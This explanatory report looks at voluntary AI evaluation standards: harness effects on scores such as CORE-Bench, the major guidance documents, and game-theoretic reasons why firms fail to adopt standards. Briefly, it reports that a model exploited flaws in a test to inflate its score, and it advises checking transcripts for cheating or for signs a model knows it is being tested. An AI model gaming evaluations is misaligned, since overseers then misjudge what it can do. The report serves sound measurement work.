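# Getting a voluntary AI evaluation standard adopted by researchers, companies, governments and the public

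## What is a voluntary AI evaluation standard, and which ones exist?

A voluntary AI evaluation standard is a shared, written set of rules for testing AI systems and reporting the results that no law requires anyone to follow. Buyers, insurers and contracts may still reward or require compliance. Other industries have used such standards for a century or more. Engineers, for example, agree on how to pull a steel bar until it breaks, so a builder in one city can rely on a measurement from a laboratory in another. AI has no standard as well established as this. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, publish test results with many of their releases. Government institutes also run tests, as do third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test AI systems they did not develop. For a long time each mostly followed its own rules. Since 2025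 several of them have written common rules, but because these are voluntary, their value depends on who adopts them.

People in the field do not quite agree on what an evaluation is. *Best Practice* (July 2026) gives the narrowest definition, a set of tasks presented to a model. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which joins the government AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union. The *Outline* (2025) of a future testing standard, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines evaluation more broadly, as any documented way of finding out how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method among many under this definition, and it follows a strict and repeatable procedure. Most published AI evaluations are tests in that sense. For example, a model gets questions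 in virology or a faulty program to repair, and a person or another program marks the result.

The model being tested often runs inside a harness, also called a scaffold. This software supplies the model's instructions, gives it tools such as a command line or a web browser, trims its working memory when that grows too long, and decides whether it may try again. The score reflects the model and the harness together, though headlines usually attribute it to the model.

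### One model, four scores

*CORE-Bench Hard* is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, in which an AI agent gets the code behind a published scientific paper and has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. A team at Princeton keeps the scores on its Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a site for comparing models under common conditions. To make comparisons fair, the team built one standard harness for this benchmark, CORE-Agent. In late 2025 the team used it to test Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had just released, and the model scored 42%. It scored 33% in the team's all-purpose harness, according to the leaderboard's page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

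About a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the same model did far better inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. The team confirmed this in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reporting that the score rose to 78%. It then found errors in the grading. The team had set the tolerance for each answer from three manual runs. Where all three gave exactly the same number, the tolerance was zero, so a correct answer that differed in a late decimal place was marked wrong. Other questions were ambiguous, and one task needed a dataset that was no longer online. Correcting these errors raised the score to 95%.

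| Model | CORE-Agent harness | Claude Code harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% (95% after corrected marking) |

Under CORE-Agent, the older of the two Opus models scores nine points higher than the newer one, but under Claude Code the newer one leads by 36 points. The team was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work with its own harness, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. The leaderboard lists only one run for each of these combinations, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

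How typical the case is remains in dispute. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the score of model M in harness H as B(M, H) and split its variance into three parts:

Var(B) = Var_M(E_H[B]) + Var_H(E_M[B]) + Var(interaction)

The first term is the spread between models, averaged over harnesses. The second is the spread between harnesses, averaged over models. The third, the interaction, is the remaining variation, which arises because some harnesses suit particular models. Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness and interaction terms together outweigh the differences between models. Part of their evidence is second-hand, from a vendor's leaderboard where six leading models span 4.9 points in one harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 alone moves 9.5 points between two harnesses.

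Comparisons like that lack a control, because running the same model in the same harness twice also gives two different scores. Liu and Han added one in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) by running seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, then repeating runs with nothing changed. On the larger of their two sets of programming tasks, eight of twelve differences between harnesses stayed within 5 points. On the harder set, swapping the harness changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning with the same harness. No harness was best overall, but OpenCode trailed its rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and led a rival by 14 with another. In these data, then, the harness has almost no general effect, but its effect still depends on the model. This does not refute Zhang and colleagues outright, because their thesis concerns evenly matched models, and the models on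 Liu and Han's larger task set ranged from about 70% to 95% in the same harness.

Benchmarks also differ in how much the harness affects their rankings of models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how well rankings agree from one harness to another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate is 0.15 for a web-browsing benchmark and 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, with wide margins around both. The two Opus models changed places on CORE-Bench Hard, even though its rankings usually hold up best. Most changes of harness are probably harmless, but a few are not, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which kind was made. That is enough to justify a standard, though it is a more modest argument than the one Zhang and colleagues make.

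Settings other than the harness also affect scores. Suppose a model solves a task one time in five. A tester who allows one attempt should expect a score of 20%, while a tester who allows ten independent attempts and counts any success has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing the model pass. A larger computing budget can also raise scores. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. The playbook also cites METR, a third-party evaluator that measures ability by how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. METR first put GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours, then at about 6 after its reviewers threw out successes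 in which the model had exploited flaws in the test.

The answer format can affect whether a test detects progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. On a later version, which had slightly different questions and required them to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Internet access can also invalidate a test. Liu and Han found that in early runs with web access, some of their models had downloaded the published solution in 71% of attempts.

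### What a standard can fix

Rules about how to test can make scores more comparable by specifying the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts, the budget and the marking. But they can also make a model look less capable than it is. The Princeton team used a single harness, CORE-Agent, so that scores would be comparable, and it turned out to lower the newest model's score. The Network says evaluators should always mark answers in the same way, but whether they should also give every model the same prompts and settings depends on whether they want to compare models or find out the most that one model can do.

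A standard can instead let testers choose their method but specify what they must report. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this approach because, they argue, any uniform harness favours some models over others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed reporting rules. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Disclosure lets readers see when two scores are not comparable, but does not make them comparable.

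Other standards cover who may test a model and with what access. Developers have an interest in the results of their own tests, and outsiders who see only the public product may miss what the model can do without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit body that frontier developers support, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's safety claims and add independence of method. Some evaluators have set rules for themselves. For example, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, discloses which versions of a model it could use, states publicly when its access was too limited, and refuses funding that depends on the result. AEF-1 is also a standard for third-party evaluators. NIST has begun testing models itself, through a voluntary programme that uses test data developers have not seen in advance (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation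 Program to Benchmark Performance*, July 2026).

The hardest question is what result counts as good enough. A pass mark is partly a judgement about how much risk people should accept, so it cannot be set by measurement alone. The Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, but developers still choose those thresholds themselves.

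### Certifying an organisation, certifying a model

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard that companies most often advertise, specifies none of these four things directly. It is a management-system standard, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, keeps records, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. One of the controls listed in an annex covers how the organisation verifies and validates its systems, but the organisation chooses the tests and the criteria. An auditor then checks whether the procedures exist and whether staff follow them. Two companies can therefore both hold the certificate even if only one of them tests whether its models give help with weapons. The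 certificate is evidence of orderly management, but it doesn't show how a company's models would score on any test.

It does, however, have the complete chain of checks that most evaluation standards lack. For an electric kettle, a standard sets out what a safe kettle must withstand, and a laboratory tests one and records the results. A certification body, independent of the manufacturer, then states in writing that the kettle meets the standard. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory and the certifier are competent and impartial. Because each step gives a reason to trust the one before it, a buyer who has never dealt with the manufacturer, the laboratory or the certifier can still have some confidence in the kettle.

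For AI models, the steps that should follow a test are mostly missing. One reason is that much of the existing guidance tells evaluators what they "should consider", which gives a certifier no clear grounds to fail anyone. A certifier needs requirements that two independent assessors would judge the same way. The Frontier Model Forum raised a version of this problem in its September 2025 comments to NIST, when it asked whether the planned testing standard would cover conformity assessment (formally checking something against a standard) or only developers' testing for their own purposes. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company has helped to found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into criteria that third parties can check. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already comes with certification.

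### The main documents

The Network's guidance draws heavily on AI 800-2, a draft that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released for comment in January 2026 and described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST released a different draft in August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026); TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The US government also finalised a framework for voluntary pre-release testing that month but has not published it, so outsiders cannot compare it with the others.

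| Document | Who wrote it | What it covers | What it asks for | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice, July 2026 | The Network | Automated capability tests by third-party evaluators | A defined aim, separate data for tuning and scoring, recorded settings, full logs | No |
| Playbook, May 2026 | OpenAI | Third-party tests of frontier models | The claim under test, the system, harness, budget and validity checks | No, though OpenAI applies parts of it with its own evaluators |
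| AI 800-2, draft, January 2026 | CAISI, at NIST | Automated benchmark tests by anyone | Good practice in choosing, running, analysing and reporting benchmarks | No |
| Testing standard, outline, July 2025 | NIST | AI systems of every kind | Common terms and a way to choose methods | No, and there is no standard yet |
| AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon), draft, August 2026 | NIST | AI systems of every kind | A four-stage method for designing one's own assessment | No |
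| STREAM, August 2025 | Researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI, Stanford and elsewhere | Reports on chemical and biological benchmark tests | Up to 23 disclosures per test | Anyone can grade a report; three of the authors have done so |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | Two international standards bodies | An organisation's procedures | A working management system for AI | Yes, if the organisation seeks certification |

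The Network's most concrete advice concerns elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. If evaluators make these adjustments using the same questions that produce the final score, the score will overstate the model's ability. They should therefore split the questions into three separate sets: a handful to explore with, some 70 to 80% to tune on, and the remaining 20 to 30% to use once, for the published result. These shares are a rule of thumb and matter less when there are many questions. Evaluators should also record how much reasoning effort they allowed, which company's servers ran the model and whether its safeguards were on. If one model marks another's answers, they should check a sample of the marks against human judgement. They should also read transcripts for signs of cheating or remarks that suggest the model recognised it was being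 tested.

This guidance is sensible but narrow. It doesn't cover tests of agents, safeguards, or how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps a person do wrong. CORE-Bench tests agents, so the guidance doesn't cover it, although the Network notes that many of the same practices apply. The Network also doesn't say which steps an evaluator should skip if it is short of money, as most third-party evaluators are.

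OpenAI's playbook covers agents and offers a good way to handle the conflicting CORE-Bench scores. It says an evaluator should first decide what claim the test will support. A test of what a system can do at its best should use the strongest setup that a capable user would plausibly have. By that standard, 78% was the better figure for Opus 4.5, and 42% was a failure of measurement. A comparison of two systems should hold the tasks, marking and budget fixed, and use a common harness or set of harnesses chosen in advance. A test of safeguards should attack them as hard as the relevant adversary would. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, the report should call the score a lower bound. OpenAI also has a stake in the choice of harness. It suggests its own open-source harness, Codex CLI, as a possible common harness for coding comparisons, and asks evaluators of its models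 to run at least a baseline in Codex. The baseline is reasonable because customers use Codex, but given Liu and Han's results, rivals should not assume that a harness is neutral.

NIST's work is slower and more general. AI 800-2 was still a draft when the Network built on it in July 2026, and NIST still listed its testing standard as an outline at the end of that month. Once NIST has a full draft of the standard, it will offer it to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standardisation. If the international subcommittee takes it up, NIST will have no more say than any other contributor. NIST doesn't intend to prescribe particular tests, because it thinks the methods are changing too fast. TEVV-Athlon is even less prescriptive. It helps each organisation build an assessment to suit its own aims, so two organisations could both follow it faithfully and get results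 that can't be compared.

The Frontier Model Forum welcomed the testing outline but asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models. It argued that testers of a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays know roughly what can go wrong, because the program takes one kind of input and gives one kind of output. But nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. The Forum also wanted the standard to treat a bare model differently from a finished product with safeguards, and to have testers assess how much risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. These requests are reasonable, but the Forum represents the companies being tested, and comparing a model with existing tools will often make it look safer.

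### Signing up and following through

STREAM is the easiest of these documents to measure a report against, because McCaslin and colleagues wrote it as a checklist. It has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives (one group for human markers, another for automatic marking). If publishing a detail would be dangerous, a developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation instead. The criteria cover only the quality of the report, so a full and honest account of a poor test would score well.

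Reed and colleagues graded three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, at least in part, for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were each met by at least one company, so every company could have improved a good deal by copying the others. No report gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or said what result would have overturned its conclusion. The grades call for some caution because all three graders had helped write STREAM, although they sent the grades to the companies for objections. Because the reports came out before STREAM, the grades are a baseline against which someone could later measure adoption.

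If one of these companies announced its support for STREAM, that would be nominal adoption, meaning an endorsement or signature without evidence that the company follows the standard. The adoption would be substantive if the company's next report met 20 criteria where its last met 11, and outsiders could confirm this by reading the report. The distinction also applies to certificates. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may have substantively adopted that standard without doing anything about how it tests a particular model.

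What it takes to adopt a standard in substance depends on the adopter. Researchers have to run tests by the common rules and publish the harness, budget and number of runs with the score, even when a rerun makes a result look less impressive. Companies that develop models have to do the same in their own reports, and may also have to give outsiders enough access to check them. Companies that only use AI can adopt a standard by refusing to rely on scores that do not meet it.

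Public buyers have similar power on a larger scale. A ministry adopts an evaluation standard when it writes the standard into its tenders and has staff who can read the evidence bidders submit. If no official enforces the requirement, adoption is only nominal. In the United States, NIST has announced an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, to support evaluation during purchasing.

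Members of the public don't run tests or sign anything, so for them adoption can only mean seeing a result, understanding roughly what it covers, and letting it affect which systems they use or trust.

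## Why might nobody adopt a standard that would benefit everyone?

An industry can fail to adopt a standard even when every firm in it would be better off if they all adopted it. Firms may each be waiting for the others to go first, they may prefer to let the others bear the cost, or they may all want a common standard but disagree about which one. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing about another. The games below use invented numbers to show how each problem works. In all of them, adoption means substantive adoption, since signing alone takes almost no money or effort.

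### Waiting for the others

Suppose ten firms are each deciding whether to adopt a standard. Adopting costs a firm 6, and the firm gains 1 for every other adopter because it can compare its results with theirs. A firm that stays out gets 0. If k other firms adopt, an adopter ends up with k − 6.

If all ten firms adopt the standard, each gets 9 − 6 = 3, and a firm that dropped out would get 0. If none adopt, each gets 0, and a firm that adopted alone would get −6. Both outcomes are stable because no firm can do better by changing only its own choice. Every firm prefers full adoption, but that preference isn't enough to move them there from no adoption.

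Each firm's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. If it thinks each of the other nine will adopt the standard with probability p, it expects 9p of them to adopt. Joining is worthwhile only if that number is above six, so p must be above two thirds. Ten firms that all favour the standard, but give one another a 60% chance of adopting it, will all stay out.

Suppose some firms commit to adopting whatever happens. With six committed adopters, the next firm only breaks even by joining. With seven, each of the remaining three gains at least 1 by joining, so they all join, which makes seven the tipping point. An outside bonus of 2 per adopter, perhaps from a government or a foundation, cuts the net cost to 4 and the tipping point to five. The sponsor can stop paying once all ten have joined, because each firm then gets 3 without the bonus.

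A sponsor may be able to get all ten firms to adopt the standard without spending anything. It could promise to cover the loss of any firm that adopts when too few others do, and to pay a small sum on top. Adopting would then always be better than staying out, so all ten would adopt and the sponsor would owe nothing. The firms could also do this without a sponsor, by signing a pledge that takes effect only when eight have signed. Each signatory would know that at least seven others were adopting too, so none would have a reason to back out.

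### Letting others pay

In the free-riding game, adoption still costs 6, but each adoption gives 1 to each of the ten firms, whether or not that firm adopts. Safety testing may work like this if it prevents an accident that would damage the whole industry's reputation. Each firm gets 10 − 6 = 4 if all ten adopt, and 0 if none do.

Again, let k be the number of other firms that adopt. A firm that stays out gets k. A firm that adopts gets k + 1 − 6, or k − 5. Staying out is better by 5 whatever the others do. Even with nine adopters, the tenth firm gets 9 by staying out and only 4 by joining. So if seven firms commit to adopting, the other three still have no incentive to join. The seven get 1 each, while the other three get 7 each. The seven are still better off than if nobody had adopted, but any one of them would get 6 by leaving.

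The bonus of 2 that helped in the waiting game would have no effect here. Only a reward for adopting, or a penalty for staying out, of more than 5 will change a firm's choice. A pledge works only if a firm would lose more than 5 by breaking it. If a penalty is large enough to work, every firm adopts, so none is penalized and each gets 4 instead of 0. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that an insurance mandate might raise frontier developers' profits as well as public welfare. The industry would keep the public's trust by avoiding an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island.

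Free-riding gets worse as a group grows. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) traces the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who reasoned that each member of a large organisation receives too small a share of the common benefit to justify contributing. If one adoption in the game produces a total benefit of 10, split equally among all the firms, an adopter in a group of two receives 5, which is 1 less than its cost of 6. In a group of ten the shortfall is 5, and in a group of a hundred it is 5.9. A handful of frontier developers should therefore be easier to organise than thousands of companies that use AI.

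The penalty can also come from the future. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives an exact condition under which firms that meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to end it. For this game, suppose firms choose afresh each year and all stop adopting for good once they catch one of them shirking. The shirker gains 5 this year and loses 4 in every later year. If it values next year's payoff at δ times this year's, it will keep adopting as long as

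4δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 5/9, or about 0.56.

If the others take an extra year to notice, δ has to be at least about 0.75. If they can never check, the threat deters no one. Carrying it out is also unattractive, since nine firms would have to give up testing to punish one.

### Disagreeing about which standard

Suppose two groups of firms have each written a standard. If each group keeps its own, both get a payoff of 2. If both use the same one, the group that switched gets 3 and the group that kept its own gets 5, because it already has the tools and trained staff. If they somehow swapped standards, both would get 0.

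| | Group B uses A's standard | Group B uses its own standard |
|---|---|---|
| Group A uses its own standard | A gets 5, B gets 3 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |
| Group A uses B's standard | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 5 |

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) uses this kind of game to analyse technical standards. It lists several reasons why one side might gain more than the other, including existing investments, a head start in building products, and patents. Once both groups use the same standard, neither gains by switching alone, but each would rather the other gave way. If they must choose at the same time without talking, and neither has any reason to expect to win, the only solution that treats them alike is for each to insist on its own standard five times out of six. They then settle on a common standard only 28% of the time, and each gets an average payoff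 of 2.5, barely more than it would get by never trying.

A general bonus for adopting a standard doesn't help, since both groups have already adopted one. If only one group commits to its own standard, that settles which one both will use, but if both commit, they keep separate standards. Compensation is more promising because a common standard produces a total benefit of 8, compared with 4 for separate standards. The group whose standard is chosen can pay the other 1, leaving each with 4.

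| Remedy | Waiting for others | Free-riding | Rival standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some firms commit first | The rest join once enough have committed | Nobody follows | Works if only one side commits |
| Small bonus | Lowers the tipping point | No effect | No effect unless it favours one standard |
| Large reward or penalty | Works, but costs more than necessary | Works | Works only if it favours one standard |
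| Talks without a binding agreement | Often enough | Little use, since everyone gains by promising and then staying out | Helpful, but slow |

### Why a good standard can stall

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner (1985) asked in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* whether the benefits of sharing a standard could trap an industry in an inferior one. They found that this can't happen if firms have the same preferences and know everything about one another. A version of the waiting game shows why. The ten firms choose in turn and can see each other's choices. The last firm will join if the other nine have. The ninth knows this, so it will join if eight have. The same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, so the first can safely join.

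Firms may fail to adopt a standard that would benefit them all when they don't know each other's costs. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. Suppose each of ten firms believes there is a 40% chance that any other firm's costs are too high for it ever to adopt. A firm that goes first can then expect at most 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 followers, too few to cover its cost of 6. So no firm goes first, even if every firm's cost is in fact 6 and all ten would gain from adopting.

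A straw poll could end the waiting game, since no firm in it gains by misleading the others. Farrell and Saloner found that communication removes inertia when firms want the same thing but don't know it, and can make inertia worse when their interests differ. A poll has little value in the free-riding game, because every firm wants the others to believe it is about to adopt.

Firms may also be unsure how many adopters are enough. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments modelled on climate policy, in which players must together contribute enough to avert a catastrophe. When players didn't know how much was needed or what reaching that threshold would do, contributions collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. The games are only a rough guide to how firms would treat a standard, because players who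 contribute nothing are saved too, and so may hold back to free-ride as well as to wait for others. But the results suggest that a sponsor should say publicly how many adopters it needs and how many it has.

The waiting game assumes ten identical firms. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, studied what happens when some are larger or better known. They were interested in network effects, which arise when a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. In their model, a buyer will pay up to

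r + v(yᵉ),

where r is what the product is worth by itself, yᵉ is the number of users the buyer expects in its network, and v is the value of a network that size. Because the expected number is what counts, beliefs can fulfil themselves. Buyers will pay more for the product of a firm they expect to dominate, and so the firm does dominate. If every product works with every other, all the users form one network and the model has only one outcome.

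Compatibility takes away the advantage of a firm that already has a large network. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society overall. Small and little-known firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. Their model covers products in a single period, and they were reluctant to draw policy conclusions from it. Similarly, an AI developer whose test reports buyers already trust may have little to gain from a standard format that makes a newcomer's reports easy to compare with its own. It may prefer that other firms not adopt the standard, even if its own adoption would lead them to do so.

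### Committees, leaders and certifiers

When parties favor rival standards, at least one has to give way. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways of settling on a standard. In a committee, the parties negotiate before anyone makes an irreversible choice. In a market, each can commit without negotiating, which works if one moves first and the other follows but fails if they commit to different standards. In their model, the committee reaches agreement more often, though more slowly, and does better overall even after accounting for the delay. A mixed system, in which the parties negotiate but either may break off and commit, does better still because that threat improves the committee's performance.

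The delay can be long, because a committee that works by consensus often turns into a war of attrition, in which the side that can hold out longer wins. In the game above, a group that holds out gives up 1 for each period of waiting but gains 2 in every later period if it wins, so both sides may think holding out is worthwhile. The contest can favour the better proposal when only its backers know how good it is. But Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, show that an immediate random choice sometimes does better than waiting. A neutral party with the power to break deadlocks can do better than either waiting or choosing at random, even if it doesn't know which proposal is better.

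Another solution is a converter, which lets each side keep its own system and translates between them. Nobody has to agree on a winner or bear the whole cost of switching, though some information may be lost in translation. Firms can also use converters strategically. In Farrell and Simcoe's example, Atari built one so that its customers could play games written for Nintendo's console, and Nintendo blocked it by asserting its intellectual property.

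The sponsor of a standard can also try to win over users by getting an outside body to endorse it, and can usually choose which body to ask. Lerner and Tirole (2006) analyse this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping*. A tougher body is less likely to endorse the standard, but its endorsement persuades more people. The sponsor therefore looks for the most lenient body whose endorsement would still persuade users to adopt the standard.

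Suppose users will adopt a standard only if they think it is at least 50% likely to be sound. A lenient certifier approves all sound standards and half of the unsound ones, and a strict certifier approves only sound ones. Neither the sponsor nor the users know beforehand whether the standard is sound. If users initially think it is 40% likely to be sound, lenient approval raises their estimate to 57% (0.4 ÷ 0.7), which is enough for them to adopt it. The sponsor has a 70% chance of getting that approval. If users start at 20%, lenient approval raises their estimate only to 33% (0.2 ÷ 0.6), so the sponsor needs approval from the strict certifier and has a 20% chance of getting it.

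So the more attractive standard goes to the friendlier certifier, which is also the general result in the working-paper version, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found some evidence for this in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. They studied the procedures of real standards bodies, and higher-quality standards tended to go to bodies friendlier to sponsors. A lenient certifier is therefore not proof of a weak standard. But the arithmetic above holds only if users know how lenient each certifier is. If they mistake the lenient one for the strict one, the sponsor of the weaker standard will go there too.

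### Settling too early

Most of these remedies speed up adoption, which is harmful if the standard is poor. Once all ten firms in the waiting game have paid 6 to adopt the standard, each gets 9 a year from the other adopters. Someone might then write a better standard that also costs 6 to adopt but gives each firm 2 a year for every other adopter. If all ten firms switched together, each would get 18 − 6 = 12 in the first year, more than the 9 it gets now. But a firm that switched alone would lose the 9 and pay another 6.

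If k others have already moved to the new standard, a firm gets 2k − 6 by joining them and 9 − k by staying with the old one. It does better by moving only once six others have moved. Without an old standard, four would be enough. If the new standard gave only 1.5 per fellow adopter, each firm would get 7.5 in the first year after a joint move, less than the 9 it already has. Firms that consider only that year would refuse even a joint move, though all of them would have done better to wait for the new standard instead of adopting the old one.

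Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, found that existing users can make an industry either too slow or too quick to change standards. The first users to switch bear more than their fair share of the temporary incompatibility, which can hold back a worthwhile change. But a new standard also strands users of the old one, and the industry may switch too readily because those who switch don't bear that loss.

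Economists disagree about how often markets get stuck with an inferior standard. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David presented as an inferior layout that survived because everyone had learned it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the evidence and argued that markets normally adopt the best available technology when the gain exceeds the cost of switching. Farrell and Simcoe think the dispute is hard to settle because researchers can't give technologies early leads at random and compare the results.

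Waiting doesn't necessarily avoid lock-in. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) warns that market leaders may establish a standard by deploying their products well before a formal committee finishes its work, and that the result is then hard to harmonise later. Starting early also leaves less to fight over, because parties haven't yet invested in a design. Farrell and Simcoe cite research showing that delays at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, grew as the internet became a commercial platform. But early standards rest on less experience. That matters a great deal in AI evaluation, as the Princeton team found when its common harness made Anthropic's newest model look weak. One compromise is to agree only on the parts least likely to change, such as what a report has to disclose, and leave the test methods open.

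### Which problem does AI evaluation have?

Shared reporting formats look most like the waiting game, because a shared format becomes more useful to everyone as more results appear in it. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, counted 31 formats for reporting AI test results. They wrote a shared format that accepts incomplete records, and converters that translate the output of three widely used testing programs into it. Both choices make joining easier, which is the right approach if firms are waiting for one another. If adoption cost 2 instead of 6 in the game, three committed firms would be enough to lead the rest to adopt.

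But Batzner and colleagues also call evaluation infrastructure a public good, one that everybody needs and nobody has enough reason to build alone. That sounds more like free-riding, which certainly applies to building the format and may also apply to using it, because anyone can download the shared results without contributing any. Suppose firms that stay out still receive a share s of the benefit from each adopter. When all nine others have adopted, joining gives 9 − 6 and staying out gives 9s, so joining is better only if s is below one third. Above that, full adoption is no longer stable, and a committed group won't bring in the rest. Nobody seems to have measured this share for AI test results.

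Costly safety testing looks more like free-riding, because the developer pays for the tests and bears the delay while much of the benefit goes to the public and to rivals. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a demanding code of research practice, argues that a laboratory adopting the code alone would fall behind competitors that didn't. The paper calls this a coordination failure, a term that would also cover the waiting game, but its proposed remedies are the ones free-riding requires. Conferences would reject work that doesn't comply, funders would set aside 5 to 10% of their safety budgets for outside verification, and buyers would favour compliant suppliers.

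A reward or penalty affects only the choice it is attached to. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competition between laboratories and finds that those audits can lower risk only by increasing safety effort. The race doesn't slow down, because companies remain free to choose how much they put into research.

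Free-riding may not be the whole problem. It explains non-adoption only if a firm does better by staying out even when everyone else has adopted. Dasdan argues that AI development has this structure, but only if firms' payoffs actually take this form. Testing has some private benefits, such as finding faults that would drive away a developer's customers. If those benefits exceeded the cost, the developer would test without any inducement. Testing might also be worth little until everyone does it, in which case firms would be waiting for one another rather than free-riding.

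Companies' statements don't show whether they would adopt a standard once others had. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling safety "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind writing that its framework would be effective for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". A firm that wanted to adopt once others had would write that, but so would a firm looking for an excuse not to. The companies' behaviour would be better evidence. If most developers adopted a demanding test in a way outsiders could check, the rest would join unprompted if this were a waiting game and stay out if it were a free-riding game.

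The companies' frameworks for dangerous capabilities resemble rival standards. Anterola and colleagues compared the levels of hacking ability at which OpenAI and Google DeepMind require extra precautions. OpenAI's level depends on what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm the model would be expected to cause, so the same model could reach one and not the other. They suggest converting both levels into expected harm, calculated as the number of attacks, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage it does. This would make the levels comparable, and any company could still be stricter than a common minimum. But the numbers needed for the conversion are uncertain. The researchers describe their own values as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set a minimum for biological weapons.

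Some standards that appear to be rivals may not need to merge. Farrell and Simcoe point out that digital image formats coexist because they suit different uses, and standards for biological risk and coding agents, for example, could coexist for the same reason. Competing standards are a bigger problem between governments when each refuses to accept results produced under another's rules.

A dispute over standards can also conceal free-riding. A weaker threshold is usually cheaper to meet, and Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts the weaker threshold, others come under pressure to follow. A company that rejects a rival's framework may believe its own is better designed, or it may want to do less testing. One way to find out would be to offer it a standard that uses its own definitions but is as strict as its rival's.

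## Who should write the standard, and will other countries accept its results?

The people who know most about testing frontier models work for the companies that build them, or for evaluators that those companies give access to their models. A standard needs their knowledge, but buyers and foreign governments are unlikely to trust a result if they think the tested companies set the rules. The choice of author therefore affects both how good a standard is and who will adopt it.

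| Author | Expertise | Speed | Openness | Independence from the companies tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | Strong on security threats, but they usually need a developer's consent to see an unreleased model | Anything from two months to several years | Up to the agency | No models to sell, though a government may favour its own country's firms |
| Formal standards bodies | Good at precise requirements; companies supply much of the AI knowledge | About three years | National delegations see the drafts; everyone else usually buys the final text | Countries vote, but large companies can send more experts |
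| Company groups | The best knowledge of the models | Months, if the members agree | Up to the members | Weak |
| Evaluators' associations | The best knowledge of test methods | Months | Usually good | No models to sell, but they depend on developers for access and often for fees |

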